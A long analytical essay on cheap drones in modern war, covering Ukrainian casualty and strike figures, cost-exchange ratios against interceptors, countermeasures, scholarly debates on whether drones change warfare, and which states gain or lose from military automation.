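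Morale may make the biggest difference between crewed and uncrewed forces, since Lanchester's equations assume that armies fight to the last unit, and real ones usually retreat long before that. Suppose that 700 simple drones attack 300 piloted jets that have the same nine-to-one edge in quality. In a fight to the end, the jets win because their fighting strength is 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the drones' is 490,000 (700²). But if the jets' commander withdraws after losing 60 aircraft, a fifth of the force, the drones have lost about 255 and still have 445. The drones then control the sky despite being the weaker force, because the jets' commander was less willing to lose pilots than the drones' owner was to lose machines.

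## What the wars since 2022 show

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of what cheap drones can do. Most published figures come from the Ukrainian side, which films its attacks and has reasons to advertise them, so their reliability depends on who counted and how.

### What drones hit in Ukraine

The French Institute of International Relations estimated that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Ukraine's own count is the most detailed for 2026. Drone units upload video of each hit to the Delta system, and staff at Brave1, a government defence-technology body, check it. By October 27 they had confirmed that drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded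 by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). In September, drones accounted for 32,739 (71%) of the 46,230 Russian losses that the General Staff reported.

That percentage depends heavily on which count of total losses is used. Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) gives 27,829 drone casualties for the first 25 days of October, which would be about 34,500 over the whole month at the same rate. That is 64% of the 54,000 losses that the General Staff counted, but 84% of the 41,000 that Delta confirmed visually. The 84% is probably too high, because casualties from drones, which film what they hit, are easier to confirm visually than casualties from mines. DeLong's *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (2026) reprints an essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith that puts the share even higher, at 96%.

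Ukrainian units have an incentive to report as many hits as possible, because they earn points for each confirmed strike and can exchange the points for drones and other equipment (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets*, 2026). Video checks limit exaggeration, but a checker can't always tell from a few seconds of film whether a man is dead, badly hurt or lying still. Ukrinform reports that European governments also blame drones for the rise in Russian deaths (*Russia's battlefield losses surge in recent weeks due to Ukrainian drones*), so the Ukrainian government is not the only one making the claim.

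More drone strikes have not meant more casualties. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted about 105,800 verified drone strikes in January and more than 200,000 in June (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, 2026). Over the same period, Russian casualties from drones fell from nearly 30,000 to 27,072. Russian soldiers may have become harder to find, or drone crews may have turned to supply vehicles and equipment. Most strikes are not on people. The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, hit 305,700 targets in 11 months, of which 90,470 were soldiers, according to United24 Media (2026).

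The evidence on vehicle losses is weaker. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, attributed 75% of Russia's destroyed equipment to drones in Ukrinform's *Kostenko*. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* cites reports that FPV drones caused half of Russia's T-90 tank losses. Neither figure includes the vehicles that commanders keep away from the front. By September 2026, with drones able to hit almost anything within 20 km of the front, Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, according to a Ukrainian military spokesman.

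Ukrainian soldiers face the same danger. A Ukrainian radio specialist quoted by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) said that 70% of the injuries at one medical facility near Pokrovsk in 2025 came from FPV drone attacks along roads. One facility is a small sample, and this one also treated civilians.

### How many drones each hit takes

Neither army publishes how often its drones miss. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the success rate of FPV drones at 20–50%, or two to five drones per hit, based on fragmentary Ukrainian sources. One hit often fails to stop a vehicle fitted with metal screens and layers of rubber. According to data from Ukrainian special operators, disabling a target took an average of 10 to 15 drones. At $500 each, those drones cost $5,000 to $7,500, while a modern tank costs several million dollars.

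The June figures allow a rough check. Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones that month and Ukraine about 1.5 times as many, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), so Ukraine launched about 450,000. Ukraine had 200,000 verified strikes, which works out to a little over two FPV drones per strike. The true ratio must be higher, because other types of drone made some of the strikes. Ukraine also launched about 17 FPV drones for every Russian it killed or badly wounded. Seventeen drones cost about $8,000, less than a third of the average Russian regional signing bonus, and Ukraine's drones also hit many other targets.

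Smith writes that Ukraine uses around 60,000 FPV drones a day. That would be four times the June rate. It would also amount to about 22 million a year, more than twice as many as even President Zelensky claims the country builds.

### Movement of the front

In the war's fourth year, to February 2026, Russia occupied between 4,300 and 4,800 square kilometres, or about 360 to 400 a month, without breaking through, according to OSW (2026). Since May 2026 it has averaged only 10.5 square kilometres a month, according to an AFP analysis of ISW's maps reported in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*.

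Heavy fighting can produce only a small net change in territory. In November 2026, Russian forces captured or consolidated 196.5 square kilometres and Ukrainian forces cleared 214.2, according to ISW figures reported in Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). ISW still reports a net Russian gain of 19.9 square kilometres, apparently because it includes areas that Russian soldiers had entered but did not control. Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded that month, the most of the war. ISW divides this by the net gain to get 3,424 casualties per square kilometre. Dividing by the 196.5 square kilometres that Russia took gives about 350, which is a fairer measure of Russian losses per square kilometre of advance.

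Drones probably explain part of the slowdown, because an army that loses fuel and ammunition 50 km behind the front will attack less, regardless of the fighting at the front. ISW geolocated 41 Ukrainian medium-range strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March, mostly on Russian forces and equipment behind the front, and said that they impeded Russian advances (reported in Ukrinform, *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones*, 2026). In May, Russia had its first monthly net loss of territory in years (RSIS, 2026).

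Russian command is a rival explanation for the rise in losses. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian 1st Azov Corps as saying that Russian officers are given deadlines for taking ground and lose the ability to stop a failing attack. The casualty figures partly support this. From October to November, total Russian losses rose by about 26%, while losses to the Unmanned Systems Forces rose by 19%, from 16,796 to 20,002, according to UA.News' *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (2026). Other drone units may have caused the additional losses, but sending more men into attacks would produce the same pattern.

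Attacks still work sometimes. Zelensky says that Ukrainian airborne troops have recovered 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements around Oleksandrivka since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026). Russia spent the autumn trying to break through near Dobropillia and risked weakening another part of its line by doing so, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). Fog can also help attackers. When Russian troops advanced under fog on November 13, the number of soldiers that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces counted as hit that day fell to 437 from 688, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (2026).

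### Remote control, autonomy and ground robots

Nearly all of this evidence concerns remotely piloted weapons. The operator of an FPV drone can see the target live until impact, as ISW notes in discussing Russian attacks on civilians. The Shahed flies itself, but to coordinates that a person chose, much as a cruise missile does.

Software increasingly handles the final stage of an attack. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine widely uses small vision models, which have millions of parameters (adjustable internal numbers) rather than the billions in a large language model. These models run on NVIDIA Jetson Orin computers, which are about a fourteenth as powerful as a data-centre processor. In 2025 the company Auterion promised Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits, enough for about two days of FPV launches at the June 2026 rate.

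An article in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) finds no evidence that any country has used an AI weapon without a person in the loop. This conflicts with the report, relayed by Fakti.bg, that both armies have used a few fully autonomous attack drones. The two may partly differ over definitions, since a drone that homes in on a truck by itself is semi-autonomous if an operator picked the truck. Either way, such attacks are too few to affect the casualty figures. The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that cheap, accurate weapons are effective in large numbers, but only weak evidence about how armies of machines with copied skills would perform.

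The same caution applies to ground robots that have fought "alone", meaning without infantry beside them. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, some firing machine guns and others laying or clearing mines. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and explosive-carrying robots. Another Ukrainian unit reported that an armed robot had held a position for about six weeks, with crews regularly reloading and repairing it. These are claims by the units involved, and operators controlled the machines from a distance. The cases show that robots can sometimes spare infantry the most dangerous part of an assault. Smith, a drone enthusiast, still writes that holding territory requires people who hide in dugouts for months at a time.

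### What each side paid

To count the target's value as well as the prices, suppose that an interceptor costs *c*, that it raises the target's chance of surviving by *q*, and that the target is worth *V*. Firing is worthwhile when

*qV > c*, or *V > c/q*.

A $1 million missile that raises a power station's chance of escaping damage by 80 percentage points is worth firing if the damage would exceed $1.25 million. This calculation assumes the missile can be replaced. If it is one of the last ten and ballistic missiles are on the way, firing it at a drone leaves one fewer to stop them, a loss much greater than the missile's price.

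#### Shaheds over Ukraine

In December 2025, 17.3% of Russia's long-range drones hit something, or 28.2% excluding decoys, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. At the Ukrainian estimate of $70,000 per armed drone, Russia spent about $250,000 on armed drones per hit. Each hit also used about 2.2 decoys, which would raise the total to roughly $270,000 if a decoy costs $10,000 (a guess). Horowitz and Schwartz predicted in 2024 that a success rate of 10% or 20% would be financially sustainable, and Russia has sustained it.

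The cost of shooting down a Shahed depends on the weapon Ukraine uses, which can be anything from a machine gun to a Patriot missile, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*. A small interceptor drone costs about $3,000, so two of them cost less than a tenth as much as the Shahed they bring down. A NASAMS missile costs about $1 million, or 14 times as much as the Shahed, and a Patriot missile about $4 million, or 57 times. A large electrical transformer can cost several million dollars and take more than a year to replace, so even a NASAMS missile may be good value if it protects one. These price comparisons also leave out casualties. Drones of all kinds killed at least 1,376 civilians in 2025 and wounded 10,089, according to UNN.

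Larger raids did not always overwhelm the defence. The hit rate fell to 5% in some very large attacks deep into Ukraine but reached 40–50% on days with 100 to 200 drones. This looks like the opposite of what the salvo model predicts, probably because deep raids give defenders hours of warning and many chances to shoot, while smaller ones often strike towns near the border. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% in October, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*.

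When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-protected Russian site, about 10 arrive, according to a Royal United Services Institute study reported in dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones during attacks*. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, each arrival costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million. Russia can't protect every site this well, so Ukraine looks for undefended ones and for fuel or other flammable material, where a few drones can do great damage, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Plichta found in *Precise mass in action* that the campaign imposed severe costs on Russia even though Russian defences could shoot the drones down.

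#### The Red Sea

The US Navy's $2 million missiles cost 40 to 100 times as much as the Houthi drones they hit. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, by Erik Davis, a US Army colonel, gives a ratio of 750, based on a $15 million SM-3 interceptor and a $20,000 drone. That ratio doesn't apply, because the SM-3 destroys ballistic missiles above the atmosphere and can't hit a drone.

The captains who fired $2 million missiles at drones were right to do so. A destroyer costs more than $2 billion and carries about 300 people. Even if a drone had only a 5% chance of crippling the ship, a missile would be worth firing if the ship were worth more than $40 million.

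The campaign as a whole went much worse for the United States. Davis puts the American cost at $5 billion in a year and the Houthis' entire strike budget at no more than the price of two SM-3 interceptors, or about $30 million. He also cites a UN estimate that the group collected $180 million a month in protection fees from shipping, so it could easily afford to continue. The American figure presumably includes the cost of ships that would have been at sea anyway, but even half of it would be more than 80 times the Houthis' budget.

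Meanwhile, according to Davis, the attacks added $200 billion to the cost of global shipping. The Houthis didn't need to hit many ships to do this. Suppose a ship and its cargo are worth $150 million, and sailing round Africa adds $1 million to the cost of a voyage. A 1% chance of losing the ship and cargo is an expected loss of $1.5 million, so the owner takes the longer route. A navy that stops 95% of the drones may therefore protect itself very well but still fail to reopen the sea to trade.

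#### Iran, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, by the Israeli military's count. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them. Reem Aminoach, a former financial adviser to Israel's chief of staff, estimated that the defence cost 4 to 5 billion shekels, or $1.1–1.3 billion. If the missiles cost $1 million each and the drones $50,000 (rough assumptions), Iran spent about $160 million. Horowitz and Schwartz correctly cite the attack as an example of defence costing more than offence. But drones made up only about 5% of Iran's spending, so this was mainly an exchange of missiles. Losing nine F-35s on the ground would have cost Israel about as much as the whole defence.

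Israel said it stopped more than 99% of about 1,000 Iranian drones and 86% of roughly 550 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025. The drones did far worse than Russia's Shaheds because they had to fly more than 1,000 km, partly over countries where hostile aircraft were waiting. The United States reportedly fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, perhaps a quarter of its stock. Each cost almost $13 million, but the defenders were more worried about running out of interceptors than about the cost.

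In some exchanges in the 2026 war, the American drones cost more than the weapons used against them. Forty-five Reapers at $16 million to $50 million each are worth between $0.7 billion and $2.3 billion. If Iran fired three $200,000 missiles for each (invented numbers), it spent $27 million. DeLong also points to American AWACS radar aircraft destroyed on the ground that year. The US Air Force priced an E-3 AWACS at $270 million in 1998 dollars. An attacker who used fifty $50,000 drones to destroy one would spend less than 1% of that.

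| Exchange | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Defender's cost ÷ attacker's | What was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed against two interceptor drones | $70,000 | $6,000 | 0.09 | Power equipment, homes, lives |
| Shahed against a NASAMS missile | $70,000 | $1 million | 14 | The same |
| Houthi drone against a ship's missile | $20,000–50,000 | $2 million | 40–100 | A $2 billion ship and its crew |
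| Iran's attack of April 2024 | About $160 million | $1.1–1.3 billion | 7–8 | Air bases and cities |

The cost ratio between interceptors and drones varies by a factor of about a thousand, mostly because of which interceptor the defender fires. Defence against cheap drones was expensive largely because defenders had bought the wrong interceptors, and Ukraine has shown that a country can correct this.

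### Countermeasures

Jamming drowns out the radio signal between the pilot and the drone. It works until the other side changes frequency. Davis finds that both armies often adapt to each other's changes in less than 12 weeks. A jammer's signal also reveals its position, which exposes it to artillery fire. Drone crews sometimes fly a second drone as a relay to strengthen the signal near the target.

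Controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but the spool's weight leaves less for explosives or a bigger battery, and the cable can snag or break. Onboard guidance also defeats jamming over the last part of the flight, once the operator has chosen the target. Both methods have made jamming less useful, but it still has value because most cheap drones depend on radio.

Interceptor drones ram other drones or explode beside them, occasionally attacking from above, where few drones have a camera. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces brought down 2,975 Russian drones in January 2026 and 7,674 in March, according to ISW's *러시아 공세 작전 평가, 2026년 4월 9일* (2026). By mid-August, Ukraine claimed to have destroyed about 195,000 fixed-wing drones and 66,000 multirotors since the start of the year. UK Defence Journal (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. If Russia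 launched FPV drones at the June rate throughout that period, it launched more than 2 million, and 66,000 would be about 3% of them. Ukraine therefore seems much better at destroying the aircraft that find targets than the small drones that attack them. Destroying reconnaissance aircraft still helps against FPV drones, because a pilot who doesn't know where the target is has to search for it on a short battery.

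A shotgun is probably a soldier's best personal defence against an FPV drone, but a poor one. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of a Ukrainian drone company, told Smith about a Russian who shot down seven before the eighth or a later one hit him. Ukrainian soldiers also carry a pocket detector called Tsukorok ("sugar"), which beeps when a drone is near and gives them a few seconds to take cover. Both armies hang nets over roads and gun positions. A cheap net can stop a drone, but the explosion may tear a hole for the next one, and somebody has to go out and mend it.

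Lasers cost little to run but destroy drones slowly. Azhnyuk says that one manufacturer described a 10-kilowatt laser that costs about $3 million, has a range of perhaps two kilometres and takes three seconds to destroy a drone. A drone flying at 30 m/s crosses two kilometres in 67 seconds, so the laser could destroy at most 22 drones from a group that arrived together, even if it needed no time to re-aim. The same money would buy 6,000 FPV drones. Azhnyuk sells drones and may be biased against lasers, but Davis also thinks that their need for power will keep them at fixed sites and on ships for now.

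The most effective countermeasure may be to spread out. Russia switched from massed assaults to infiltration by small groups, and occupied 31–34% more territory in 2025 than in 2024 with slightly fewer casualties, according to Euromaidan Press. Small groups are hard to find and unrewarding to attack, but they struggle to hold the ground they reach. Ukrainian troops spent much of November clearing them out.

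### Have drones changed the character of war?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four colleagues studied fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, mostly involving larger drones such as the Turkish TB2. They rejected the claims that drones favour the attacker, let weak states match strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They saw drones as part of an old contest between forces trying to hide and forces trying to find them, and argued that good air defences and electronic warfare can beat drones.

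They were right that large drones would be vulnerable to air defences. Russia's had largely driven Ukraine's TB2s from the front by the summer of 2022, and Iran's shot down many Reapers in 2026. They were also right that soldiers would still have to fight at close range for ground. But they underestimated the effect of drones too small and numerous to be worth shooting down with air-defence missiles. These drones can cause around 70% of the enemy's casualties even when most launches fail, so they don't need to survive air defences as a TB2 does.

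Stephen Biddle pointed out in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that armies in Ukraine were losing tanks at rates similar to those of the Second World War. As in earlier wars, attacks had succeeded against thin or surprised defences, such as those near Kharkiv in 2022, and failed against deep, prepared ones. Armies had been answering greater firepower with cover, dispersal and combined arms (infantry, armour and artillery protecting one another) since 1917, and he expected them to keep doing so.

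The stalled front of 2026 fits that account reasonably well, since Russia has been attacking prepared defences. Russia's gains from dispersal in 2025 fit it too. Older weapons still do much of the destruction. On December 2, 2026, Russia used 8,836 attack drones and 198 guided bombs, according to UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026). If each bomb weighed 500 kg and each drone carried a 2 kg warhead, that would be about 99 tonnes of bombs and 18 tonnes of drone warheads. Analysts cited by Euromaidan Press (2026) think tanks remain useful in cities and bad weather, and small infantry units and long-range artillery are now central.

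Horowitz and Davis accept much of this. Horowitz and Schwartz write that combined arms remain key to success, and Davis says that drones have not replaced tanks, artillery or people. Horowitz and Davis disagree with Biddle about mass. Davis argues that a force must now spread out to cross ground that drones watch, gather briefly to take its objective, and then scatter before more drones arrive. An infantry company that stays together after a successful attack might soon be destroyed. He also predicted that cheap drones would keep multiplying, which they have.

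Biddle could reply that this is dispersal under another name, but it now applies farther behind the front and for longer. In 1944 a tank battalion 15 km behind the front could usually refuel in a wood without much danger. In 2026 even a single supply truck at that distance is a target that a drone crew can see and follow. This has greatly changed how soldiers live, move and get wounded, but it is much less clear whether it also changes how wars are won.

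Smith makes the strongest claim, that every military not built around drones is obsolete. His main evidence outside Ukraine is Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia. A team of about 10 Ukrainians mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day and made 30 other strikes. But a participant said the NATO troops walked around without camouflage and parked vehicles in the open. Biddle would expect such a force to do badly against any modern weapon. DeLong mostly agrees with Smith, but doubts that anyone knows what happens when both sides understand drones.

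A fair test of the two views would require a well-trained army to suppress the enemy's drones, attack a prepared defence with combined arms and then try to keep its troops concentrated on the ground it had won. If Biddle is right, such an attack should be possible but with heavy losses, whereas Davis's view implies that the troops would have to scatter within hours or die. Russia's rigid command and Ukraine's shortage of infantry have prevented that test. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 9, 2026* (2026) referred to more tactical manoeuvre as both armies adopted new methods, so the present deadlock may depend on a temporary advantage in finding forces over hiding them.

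## Which states and armed groups gain and which lose

Russia and Ukraine still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers, so a large population remains a military asset. How long that remains true depends on how easily machines can replace people and on who can get the machines.

### How much population counts

Economists describe this kind of replacement with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the civilian economy with three inputs: physical capital, human labour and artificial labour. Artificial labour does tasks that would otherwise need a worker, but its owner can accumulate it like machinery.

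In a military version, *L* is the number of soldiers and *Λ* is the number of machines and software agents that do soldiers' work. One formula that combines them into an effective force *M* is

*M = [(1 − β)L^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)*.

Here *β* rises as machines become able to do more military tasks, and *ρ* measures how easily people and machines can replace each other. *Λ* depends on computing power. A state with a million platforms but only enough computers to run 300,000 copies of the software has 300,000 working machines.

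Suppose that one state has 100,000 soldiers and 400,000 machines, another has 400,000 soldiers and 100,000 machines, and *ρ* is 0.5. If *β* is 0.2, the state with more soldiers has 2.25 times the effective force of the other. If *β* is 0.5, the two have equal effective force, and if *β* is 0.8, the state with more machines has 2.25 times as much.

Suppose a small state with 10,000 soldiers wants to match a large one with 100,000 soldiers and 100,000 machines, and *β* is 0.5. If machines and people are perfect substitutes (*ρ* = 1), the small state needs 190,000 machines. If *ρ* is 0.5, it needs about 284,000, and as *ρ* approaches zero, it needs a million. If *ρ* is −1, no number of machines is enough, because the machines need people to work with them.

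The civilian model assumes that *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, which seems reasonable for intercepting missiles or watching a border. The assumption looks too optimistic for a ground war, where people still have to hold positions and maintain the machines, so population probably matters more there than it does in the model.

Industry has mattered more than population before. According to CNAS (2021), Europe, China and India had broadly similar shares of world manufacturing in 1790. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. But industry can't explain all of that expansion. Britain's East India Company had beaten its main Indian rivals by 1818, before factories had created much of the gap in manufacturing, and most of its soldiers were Indian.

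Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, objects that military power "is not a simple production function". The United States had far better inputs than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not win decisively. A state can therefore have a much larger *M* than its opponent and still fail to get what it fought for.

### Four kinds of state

The table compares a large industrial power, an ageing middle power, a rich small state and a poor populous one. The economic figures are rounded estimates for 2024. The last column uses the American price of $35,000 for a LUCAS attack drone, although China could surely build one for less.

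| | Population | GDP | Manufacturing output | Computing power | Drones that 0.1% of GDP would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 billion | $18.7 trillion | $4.7 trillion | Second to the United States | 535,000 |
| South Korea | 52 million | $1.9 trillion | About $450 billion | Over 260,000 NVIDIA processors announced in 2025 | 53,000 |
| Singapore | 6 million | $550 billion | About $100 billion | Data centres of about 1.4 gigawatts | 16,000 |
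| Ethiopia | 132 million | About $150 billion | Under $10 billion | Very little | 4,300 |

China is strong on every measure compared here. It would gain from automation mainly because it can build the machines itself and replace them during a war, which few other countries can do. Its population is shrinking, but that would not limit the size of its army for a very long time.

South Korea probably has the most to gain from the machines. Its number of 20-year-old men fell by about 30% between 2019 and 2025, and its armed forces shrank by about 20% to roughly 450,000, while North Korea has more than a million soldiers. By the formula *N = r/λ*, a 30% fall in recruits eventually means a 30% smaller army unless the loss rate falls too. But South Korea has advanced factories and makes much of the world's computer memory. It developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous sentry gun for the border with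 the North, years before cheap drones transformed the fighting in Ukraine.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) expected such technology to especially attract rich countries with few people or expensive labour, such as Australia, Canada and many European countries. He described Israel as a classic example. Joshi points out in the ChinaTalk interview that most European armies have shrunk and have few reserves, so software that trains a drone pilot in half an hour would help them most after heavy early losses.

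Automation gives Singapore more military power than its population would otherwise allow, but the spread of the same machines also makes it easier to attack. Singapore has less than a twentieth of Ethiopia's people and can afford nearly four times as many drones. However, its factories, ports, power stations and data centres all stand on about 740 square kilometres, within range of cheap drones launched from outside its borders. It would also depend on foreign suppliers for replacements.

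Ethiopia loses relative military power because it has plenty of potential soldiers, whom automation makes less valuable. It can still buy foreign machines. In late 2021, when rebel forces from Tigray had advanced to within a few hundred kilometres of the capital, imported armed drones helped the government push them back. The government used the drones alongside an enormous mobilisation of people. A poor state that relies on imports can lose its supply whenever the seller decides to stop selling. Ethiopia could also use its cheap hydroelectric power, much of which it has sold to foreign bitcoin miners, to host data centres, but the owners of the processors would decide what ran on them.

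### The case that cheap machines spread power

For decades, advanced weapons did not spread much. *To compete or strategically retreat?* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2025) scores countries from 1980 to 2017 on eight parts of precision strike: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighters, submarines, surveillance and reconnaissance, guided munitions, and satellites. The scores measure quality, such as range, payload and speed, not how many weapons a country has. The United States has kept a strong lead since at least the late 1980s.

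Countries whose rivals had moderate capabilities scored more than twice as high as countries whose rivals were very weak or very strong. Horowitz and Schwartz explain that a state has little reason to spend against a weak rival and little hope of catching up with an overwhelming one. The American lead therefore probably discouraged some countries from competing on the same terms. A commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that Iran chose asymmetrical warfare because its enemy had better technology.

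The dataset is good evidence of the American lead, but it can't show whether cheap drones have reduced that lead, because it stops in 2017 and leaves out quantity. The evidence that they have reduced it comes from individual wars. In their 2024 article, Horowitz and Schwartz note that Ukraine could make four million drones a year when it ranked about 135th in the world in GDP per person. The Houthis build their own versions of Iranian drones and have attacked ships with uncrewed boats.

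Other armed groups have also gained. In October 2023, rebels in Myanmar dropped bombs from commercial drones in an offensive that captured scores of army posts. The army then bought drones and jammers, many of them Chinese, and by 2025 it had retaken some of the towns it had lost. The rebels' advantage came partly from adopting drones first, and it shrank once the richer army had them too.

The age of an armed group may affect how quickly it adopts a new weapon. Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* used suicide bombing as a case, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF dispute his use of age to measure flexibility and think size would be a better measure. The Houthis adopted long-range drones quickly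 even though the group was neither new nor small. Iranian help probably mattered more than their age or size, and a group that already fires rockets doesn't have to reorganise much to launch drones.

Armed groups have mainly gained the power to hurt and obstruct. A group can use a few hundred drones to frighten shipping companies or empty an airport, but not to govern a province. Groups that hold territory also have to defend it against governments with far more drones.

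### The case that machines concentrate power

Horowitz's 2018 article also describes how AI could help countries that are already strong. If military AI comes mostly from commercial products, it should spread quickly and give many countries systems of similar quality. They would then compete on quantity, which favours those with factories. If the most useful programs have no civilian equivalent, or if only the richest states can afford the computing power to train them, the first countries to develop them could keep their lead longer.

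Each case can be right at a different level of technology. Remotely controlled drones and drones that fly to fixed coordinates spread military power, because weak states and armed groups can build them from commercial parts.

Software that recognises a target and steers a drone through the last part of its flight spreads almost as easily. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Grey-market suppliers provide Russia with the NVIDIA computers that run such software. An armed group could buy last year's module fairly easily but would struggle to keep the software up to date.

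Power begins to concentrate when thousands of different machines have to work together, because the software that coordinates them needs secure communications, large amounts of military data and realistic tests against jamming. Large uncrewed jets also concentrate power because few countries can build them. Steckler expects the American fleet to split into many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous aircraft, which can carry better computers and sensors.

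Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, probably concentrate power the most. Training them takes enormous data centres, and a state that wants to use them in war has to protect those data centres and their staff from attack. But running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, so power stays concentrated only as long as the owner can keep the model from being stolen and stay ahead of imitators.

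*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a non-state group could build an automated army from scratch, but this would require factories that a government would probably notice. Taking over an existing army through a cyberattack seems more plausible, because the attacker would gain the machines that the victim lost. A state that automates its whole military with one poorly protected system could therefore give a small group more power than any number of cheap drones would.

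### China's factories and American AI

China manufactures about 1.6 times as much as the United States by value. If the two countries' fleets had the same ratio, each American machine would have to be about 2.6 times as effective as a Chinese one to make up the difference under the square law. The gap is far wider for small drones. Chinese drones have 90% of the American commercial market and over 80% of the world's, according to Steckler. If China could build ten times as many small drones as the United States, each American one would have to be 100 times as effective under the square law, or ten times under the linear law.

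High production costs are a further problem for the United States. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it paid its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000 a month. One manufacturer claimed that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the ban on Chinese parts. That looks exaggerated, since the Pentagon pays about nine times what a simple Ukrainian FPV drone costs, and the drone it buys is better.

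The American advantage is in computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, though its data covered only a small part of the world's machines. The United States and its allies also dominate the market for advanced AI chips, including those that drones carry. Drones need more of the older chips that handle flight control and communications, and China is on course to control that market.

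A cyberattack or a short war fought with existing weapons would favour the side with better software. In a long war of attrition, China's factories would matter more, because better software can't replace motors that nobody outside China makes in sufficient numbers. The United States could use its lead in AI to design better factories and find substitutes for Chinese parts, but it would need to do much of that before the war began.

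### Why owning the technology is not enough

In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required relatively little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and a lot of reorganisation. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most navies instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers.

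Being the first to develop a weapon doesn't guarantee success. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so attached to battleships that it first used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies saw that the aircraft could do the attacking. A country with few of the older weapons can benefit from a new one that makes them obsolete. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own large fleet out of date, which gave Germany a chance to catch up.

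Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, divides the obstacles to military AI into eight groups and considers which would survive a total war against an equal opponent:

| Barrier | American example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models do about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent would help, but might not solve the hardest problems |
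| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although some units left the drones behind | Would give way after early setbacks |
| Bureaucracy | Split responsibility slowed the purchase of Switchblade attack drones | Would speed up greatly |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Would be among the first to fall |
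| Industry | Drone makers lack alternatives to Chinese parts | Would partly remain |
| Testing | The Fire Scout helicopter drone flew in 2013 and won clearance for operations in 2019 | Would get faster, with minimum standards |
| Integration | A captain fighting the Houthis postponed an AI update because he was unsure of using it in combat | Would largely remain |
| Oversight | Pilots waited five minutes to an hour for permission to fire in Iraq and Afghanistan | Would largely remain |

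Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023, ran into several of these barriers. The Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. The Pentagon also gave units no new doctrine for using the systems.

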